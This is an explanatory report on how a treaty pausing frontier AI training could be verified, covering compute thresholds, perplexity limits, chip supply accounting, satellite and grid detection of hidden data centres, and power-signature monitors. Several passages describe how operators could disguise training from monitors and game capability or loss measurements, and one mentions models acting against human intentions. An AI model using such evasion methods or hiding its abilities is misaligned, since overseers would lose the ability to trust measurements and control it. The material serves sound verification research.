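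Other estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it rests on so few data points. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

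The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. About 7,900 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could train it in a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed to train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 80 |

Suppose that only sites with at least 5,000 H100s have to report. That threshold now covers every site that could train the model within a year on its own. Two years later, at the middle rate, a site with 880 H100s could do so without having to report. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start. Starting large seems safer, because finding small clusters years later would mean tracing chips that nobody had recorded. But it would also require many more harmless sites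 to report. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three or six months, which would be ambitious for a treaty.

A pause might itself slow the rate at which algorithmic progress loosens a compute limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. If future advances also help mainly in large training runs, a limit on the size of runs would reduce their value.

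Other evidence suggests faster loosening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements add another factor of 3 a year, which would bring the middle rate to about 9. AI may also be speeding up the research itself. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

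Developers could also get more out of a fixed compute allowance without any new discovery. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained", meaning that developers train a smaller model on far more data than would be most efficient for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Under a limit on training compute, a developer could instead train a larger model on less data. The model would be more capable for the same training FLOP, but more expensive to run.

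### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

A limit on the model itself would avoid this problem, since efficiency gains would show up in the measurement. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions bring the figure down. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pre-training loss:

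log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *n*

Here each *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and *n* is the number of tokens. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

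According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, this would be a small example of the software overhang that critics expect from a pause on large runs.

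Perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 120, a tokenizer that splits it into 100 tokens gives an average loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 80 gives 1.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test dataset.

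Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets them out:

- **Loss misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 yet scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
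- **Developers could game it at almost no cost.** They could change the training method so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **A limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

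In an extreme example of gaming from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model never uses the letter Z, so it gives zero probability to any text containing one and its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would easily spot this, but to find subtler tricks they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider system, preferably with limits on progress in algorithms.

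### Could a capability measure replace compute reports?

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would fill much of the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But a developer that trained a model in secret would not hand it over for testing, so inspectors would still need compute reports.

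Capability data may be no easier to share. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The companies and their association see a use for both kinds of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities, but sees compute as a useful trigger for closer evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well staff oversee AI agents.

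Capability tests could be most useful for keeping the compute threshold up to date. Epoch AI already combines capability scores with training compute to estimate how much progress comes from better software. Suppose the original limit was 10²⁶ FLOP, and an approved model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as one that took 10²⁶ when the agreement began. The limit would then be five times too loose, and the parties could lower it to 2 × 10²⁵. Developers who wanted to keep the higher limit would have a reason to make their models score badly, so the auditors would have to look for hidden abilities here too.

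## How could anyone tell that a declaration leaves nothing out?

The total compute can include only declared chips, however carefully the parties count. Inspectors would check a declaration for correctness (whether what it lists is true) and completeness (whether it lists everything it should), terms also used in nuclear inspections. They can check correctness by visiting the listed sites and counting the chips. To check completeness, they have to search for hidden capacity, meaning chips above the reporting threshold that no declaration covers, and they can't use the declaration to work out where to look.

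Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three sub-problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the agreement, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. Whether a declaration is complete depends on the last two. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first of the three to fail as compute limits are lowered, because inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Yet the eight proposals they compare concentrate on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about.

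### Balancing production against declarations

Inspectors can test for missing chips without searching for them. They start with the number of chips that factories have made and subtract everything the parties can explain:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips declared − chips exported outside the agreement − certified destructions

A single country's total supply is its production plus its imports. Suppose a country's factories and importers have supplied 2 million H100-equivalents. It declares 1.75 million, has records of exporting 150,000 and holds destruction certificates for 40,000. That leaves 60,000 unaccounted for, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days at 40% of peak speed.

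That remainder would justify questions but would not prove cheating, because some of the chips may be in warehouses or in servers awaiting installation. It is also a small difference between large numbers, so an error of up to 3% in the supply figure could put the true remainder anywhere from zero to 120,000 chips.

Public data are much too rough to show whether a declaration is complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates output from company revenue, chip prices and press reports, and the top of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. It covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract retired chips. Manufacturers have far better records of their output, so an agreement would have to give inspectors access to those records. Inspectors should also do the accounting separately for each chip model, because an error in converting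 to H100-equivalents could look like missing chips.

### The few firms that make AI chips

The production figure can be obtained because AI chips pass through very few factories. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at scale. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

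Inspectors could use one firm's records to check another's. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers deliver 8.4 million stacks to a packaging plant, which then reports 1 million finished chips. The plant should have 400,000 stacks left, enough for another 50,000 chips, and would have to show them in its stock or scrap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting the factories themselves to establish how many chips they produce. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include production tracking, but only three include factory inspections.

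Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking technically sufficient today if the parties follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, refuse almost all transfers elsewhere and halt any factory they cannot track. As a last resort, they could halt all production. A secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible because such plants are too large and complex. If algorithms improved enough to make simpler chips dangerous, one might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres using its chips. The analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and there would be many of both to stopping the world's chip factories.

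China's own chip industry makes the supply chain less concentrated than the list of firms suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI also expects Chinese memory production to grow. It projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and would still have 11 times as much in 2028. As Chinese production grows, records from TSMC and the three memory makers would cover less and less of it, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

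### Smuggled chips and old records

A smuggled chip still counts in the manufacturer's production figure, but it is missing from the records of its last lawful owner or unaccounted for in them. For example, according to the press reports in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and the suggestion that they went to China is unproven.

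Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's compute. The estimate combines two methods:

- **Chips leaving lawful channels.** Indictments and press investigations contain allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never arrived and cases that nobody detected, Epoch AI reaches a median of about 530,000.
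- **Chips on sale in China.** Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the amount each one sells, and adding an allowance for chips that bypass them, gives about 700,000.

The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on journalists' reporting and some cases appear in both. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes known, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

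For a pause, the width of these ranges is a bigger problem than the medians. Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. Holders of smuggled chips would also have a reason not to declare them. Selling the chips is legal within China, but their serial numbers could lead US investigators to the suppliers. An amnesty for chips that owners declare by a set date might help.

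For chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments obtain several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. International inspectors could check samples of these records. The draft's commentary argues that the records would give some protection even against secret state projects, because a classified programme has probably bought chips through a traceable channel at some point. Gaps in older records matter less because chip production has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock.

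### How much outsiders have traced

Epoch AI's public data suggest roughly how many chips the balance could account for without any treaty powers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

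These figures appear to be H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The number of physical chips is probably much smaller, because the newest ones each count as more than two H100s. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, most of them recent models, would be 111,000 H100-equivalents.

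A register also needs more than the names of chip owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record where chips are or who uses them, and its total for China leaves out smuggled chips. For locations, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a separate Epoch AI catalogue of data centres, which they say covers 15% of the 20.2 million. That percentage comes from an earlier, smaller total. When the catalogue launched in November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large US sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide.

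The catalogue now lists 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A small research group has therefore roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, using commercial images and public documents. Most of the other 54% is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and says that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute.

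### A million chips in one place

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If that million are H100-equivalents, running them together at 40% of peak speed could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit in the eight proposals, in about 29 days.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that one party has collected every untraced chip and connected them into a single working cluster. The chips probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, and some are old, broken or still in boxes. The cluster would also be enormous. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and draws 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, which ranks it second in the world by compute. At Epoch AI's capital cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a copy of the site would cost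 about $31 billion.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is more plausible, and it would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need nearly eight years.

The bound of a million rests on a judgement about how much more tracing would achieve. It also uses data from the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since then. Because the bound leaves out chips with known owners, it would miss a company that openly bought 500,000 chips and declared 450,000. Inspectors would catch that by comparing the company's declaration with its suppliers' sales records, so they need a balance for each owner as well as for the world.

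### Finding data centres from above

A balance can show that chips are missing but not where they are. To find them, most proposals start with satellites, which a state can use without the other side's permission. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these, but it is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison with the time each site, running at 40% of peak speed, would need to reach two possible limits.

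| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | Much larger buildings | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 290 days | 79 years |

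Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Missing smaller sites may be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a single 1-megawatt site would take years to exceed it, but the same site could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites of 5 or 8 megawatts. Four sites is also a very small sample, since a classifier that normally found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap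 and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Some large sites are hard to recognise too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat. The amount of compute that 10 megawatts can support also varies. On Epoch AI's figures, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, uses about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1. Ten megawatts would therefore support nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency and fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit below any fixed power limit.

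Outside observers can estimate a data centre's computing capacity even in a country where foreign inspectors have no access. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's data centre at Horinger from land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged that one building was running in June 2025 because a satellite image showed coloured streaks from moving fans, and in March 2026 they saw water vapour above its cooling towers. From the cooling equipment, the likely chip types and company statements, they estimate that the site had reached 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips by August 2026. However, Huawei was not hiding the site, and construction began with an official ceremony.

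Estimates like this are too imprecise to check a declared chip count. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If a power estimate implied that a site held 20,000 chips, the true number could easily be from 14,000 to 28,000, even before allowing for uncertainty about the chip type. An undeclared hall of 5,000 chips at a declared site could go unnoticed until an inspector visited.

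Sources disagree somewhat about using satellites to find sites. Scher and Thiergart rate visual and infrared imaging as feasible within a year. They suggest that infrared could identify a working data centre because its temperature changes little during the day, but doubt that visual images can distinguish AI data centres from others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes public imagery as much better for following construction at known sites than for finding unknown ones.

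The federation's two case studies show how images can be used to check an owner's claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows parts of the foundations not yet laid. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines where the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

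All these methods work less well against a party deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also stress that researchers have barely studied how effective concealment could be.

### Electricity records and random inspections

Electricity companies know about large loads that satellites might miss. A 10-megawatt site draws roughly the same power day and night, and there are few others like it. One estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size. A 0.1-megawatt site would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Getting meter data also requires the utility's cooperation, which a government could prevent if it were running the hidden site. The power lines would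 still be visible unless they were buried, and according to the draft treaty's commentary, it is unlikely that any large data centre today runs on buried lines.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a cheater who spreads a training run over many small sites in the United States. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years, the cheater would need roughly 19,800 chips running at 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak. In the paper's method, inspectors use power records to list the places that could host some of the chips, then visit a random selection.

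The arithmetic partly offsets the difficulty of spotting small sites. If *k* of *N* candidate sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, then approximately:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)*ᵏ*

With 10,000 candidate sites and one hidden site among them, inspectors would need 9,500 visits for a 95% chance of finding it. If the cheater used 20 sites, inspectors would need about 1,400 visits for the same chance of finding at least one, and with 200 sites only about 150. Splitting a cluster makes each part harder to see but gives inspectors more chances to find one. The calculation assumes that the list of candidates includes the hidden sites and that inspectors recognise the chips when they arrive.

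A low chance of detection can be enough if the penalty is severe. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* assumes that a rational party cheats only when the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the penalty were ten times the gain, a 10% chance of detection would deter cheating. It is unclear whether anyone could impose such a penalty on a major power.

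### Customs, money and people

Customs records give inspectors a second account of where chips went. The Megaspeed discrepancy emerged from a comparison of imports with installed equipment. Baker and colleagues note that data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a site that the chip records missed. An order for 80 megawatts of cooling equipment with no declared data centre at the delivery address would be worth investigating.

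Payments would also leave evidence of undeclared compute. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 85 megawatts would cost about $3.2 billion. A listed company would struggle to keep that spending out of its accounts, although a government could put it in a classified budget. Only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* mention financial intelligence.

Five of the eight include protection for whistleblowers, who could report a hidden site that no instrument had detected. A large project is more likely to be reported because more people know about it. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, 300 insiders would give a 95% chance of at least one report, while 30 would give only 26%. In practice the chances would be correlated, because workers on a secret state project would face the same vetting and threats. Legal protection at home would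 help them little unless they could also contact the inspectorate safely and leave the country.

Intelligence agencies could also use intercepted communications, informants and signs of unusual recruitment, such as AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Scher and Thiergart also list geophysical sensing, which agencies already use to detect underground construction. Outsiders cannot judge how well these methods would work for data centres. An agency may not want to reveal how it learned about a site, but it could give the inspectorate the address without explaining the source, as long as the agreement allowed inspectors to visit undeclared places.

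Several weak methods can be useful together. In the earlier example, inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, which was too low to deter cheating. A second, independent method with the same chance would raise the total to 51%, and a third to 66%. Sales records and satellite images are fairly independent, because a chip that disappears from the accounts still needs power and cooling. Satellite and aerial images are much less independent, since a building that looks ordinary in one will probably look ordinary in the other.

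## How could declared chips be shown not to be training a frontier model?

Inspectors with a complete list of chips would know where to look but not what the chips were doing. Since the same chips can do both training and inference, other states would need a way to check an operator's claim that its chips only do inference.

Even a perfect test for training would miss much of the work in reinforcement learning, because that work is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning. Inspectors can respond by making large training runs physically impossible, or by letting the chips run and checking what they did.

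### Inspectors, cameras and the off switch

Inspectors could start as soon as the host let them in, because the low-tech approach that Scher and Thiergart describe needs no new technology. They would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody takes any away. This would prove where the chips are and reveal little beyond the building's layout and equipment. But the cameras can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' requests.

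Switching the chips off would prove that they aren't training a model. Inspectors could watch staff disconnect the racks, then seal the cables and leave a meter on the building's power supply. A site with 20,000 H100s needs about 20 megawatts when running, so a shutdown would be obvious. The meter would also have to detect small loads, since even 1 megawatt is enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about a month.

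A shutdown reveals nothing about models, code or customers, and it is roughly what today's tools can support. David (in Somerville) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) both think that a reliable international agreement today would probably depend on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. The IFP warns that "pacing" frontier AI could become "a euphemism for pausing it" without better tools.

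### Slowing the links between chips

A less restrictive option is to leave the chips on but stop large numbers of them from training a model together. Groups of chips training one model have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. Serving customers takes much less traffic because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

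For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of gradients at 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. A group of chips generating 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would allow that output, but sending one set of gradients would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 62 years to reach 10²⁶.

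Real services might need a looser limit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that chatbots often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. That would raise the traffic in this example to 20 megabytes a second. Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold, each step's share would take only 10 seconds to send at the looser limit, which might barely slow the run. The tight limit could stay if equipment outside the group added the formatting. Reinforcement learning would still be harder to block, because the attempts themselves are text.

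The method reveals almost nothing about the work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would check the cables without reading any code. It is still only a design, and they see advances in distributed training as a serious threat to verification in general. In its *Summary*, a plain-language guide to Scher and Thiergart's report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours chips that can only do inference. These would have to be designed to prevent training, because a determined state might manage to train on today's specialised inference chips, however inefficiently. Introducing them also would not restrict the chips already in use.

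### What electricity use gives away

Training and inference use power in different patterns. In each training step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the software works out how to change the parameters (the backward pass) and then changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training cluster, the chips also alternate between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, about once a second.

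Researchers have tested several ways of detecting these patterns. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then improved their detection software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current it drew while running 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

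Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200, but gave the software only recordings of permitted work. The software flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings of a meter on the main supply of an entire data centre.

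| Test | Data | Open training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% of jobs classified correctly | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | All 188 episodes hidden among inference |
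| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | At least 87% over a day, against the strongest disguise |

In both studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. This gap in detection matters less for a pause on frontier training, because a developer could use low-rank adaptation to adapt an existing model but would struggle to build a new one with it. An extra rule that looked for the brief dip in power at each parameter update also raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate for this disguise to at least 98%. Their four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the only disguise that worked varied the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. In small-scale training, it required 93% to 267% more compute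 for the same result.

A bigger problem for Rahman and Tajdari's method is that the operator controls the software that reports the chip's readings. While training a model, the operator could replay readings recorded earlier during inference. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the readings. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors would have to look for that pattern. At the data-centre level, other machines with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

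Kimpson's approach is also vulnerable to an operator who corrupts the recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor with a known training job would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of open training.

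None of these tests used measurements from a real cluster of thousands of chips, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Power readings can also reveal details of the model itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure and even its weights from physical signals, so operators may object more to fast probes on each chip than to one slow meter on the building.

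### Saved records and random re-runs

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep records of the training that produced it. An inspector could then test whether the records really led to the snapshot. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, apply the idea to all the declared work at a site:

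1. As the chips work, a trusted device records hashes of their data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but from which nobody can reconstruct the data.
2. The operator declares its jobs and keeps the code, inputs and outputs.
3. Inspectors later pick jobs at random, and the operator loads the records for those jobs into a separate cluster that both sides trust.
4. That cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats part of each job and compares the results.
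5. Inspectors add up the verified chip-hours to see whether enough time remains for a forbidden run.

Since the operator doesn't know which jobs inspectors will choose, it has to keep honest records of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, no matter how many records there are. At the site with 20,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 1.6% of the chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors sampled in proportion to chip-hours, about 190 checks would give them a 95% chance of finding part of the run.

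Cankaya and colleagues also describe a device that could produce the hashes without anyone having to trust the chips. It would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and hash all the traffic. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that inspectors received only hashes. The device would also rewrite spare fields in the traffic and change its timing to stop the operator from sending hidden messages. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but their paper contains only a design. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not directly detect the training, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a hard drive.

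When work is re-run on AI chips, the same calculation can give slightly different results, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and a cheater could try to hide information within it. An operator could also deliberately run legitimate jobs inefficiently. If it declared 10 million chip-hours for work that needed only 8 million, the other 2 million could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to estimate how efficiently a job could run and compare that estimate with the power used.

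Power readings alone only loosely limit hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so they set no useful limit. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work, under the strictest conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

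The 20,000-chip site could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the same fractions applied there, 41% would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5.9% would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second figure is far below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but well above the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Power meters are much better at detecting a training rhythm than at measuring total computation.

Re-running declared work could show that it took place while revealing little more than whether it passed the check. But the cluster used for re-running would handle the developer's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart call building one that both sides trust "a tall order".

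### Features built into chips

Security features built into the chips could also help show what they are running. Secure boot allows a chip to start only approved software. Nvidia's Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted and can produce a signed statement of what software is running. Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because they give the most direct view of what a chip is doing.

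The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. China would have reason to worry that an American manufacturer had built in a way to fake it, and the United States could worry about the same thing from Huawei. An owner with a good laboratory might also extract the secret key used to sign the statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

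*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for governing inference, describes proof that a job ran inside a chip's protected area as a near-term prospect. It says that hardware-backed certificates for each output and zero-knowledge proofs still need research. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a stated computation produced a given output, and can do so without revealing the underlying data.

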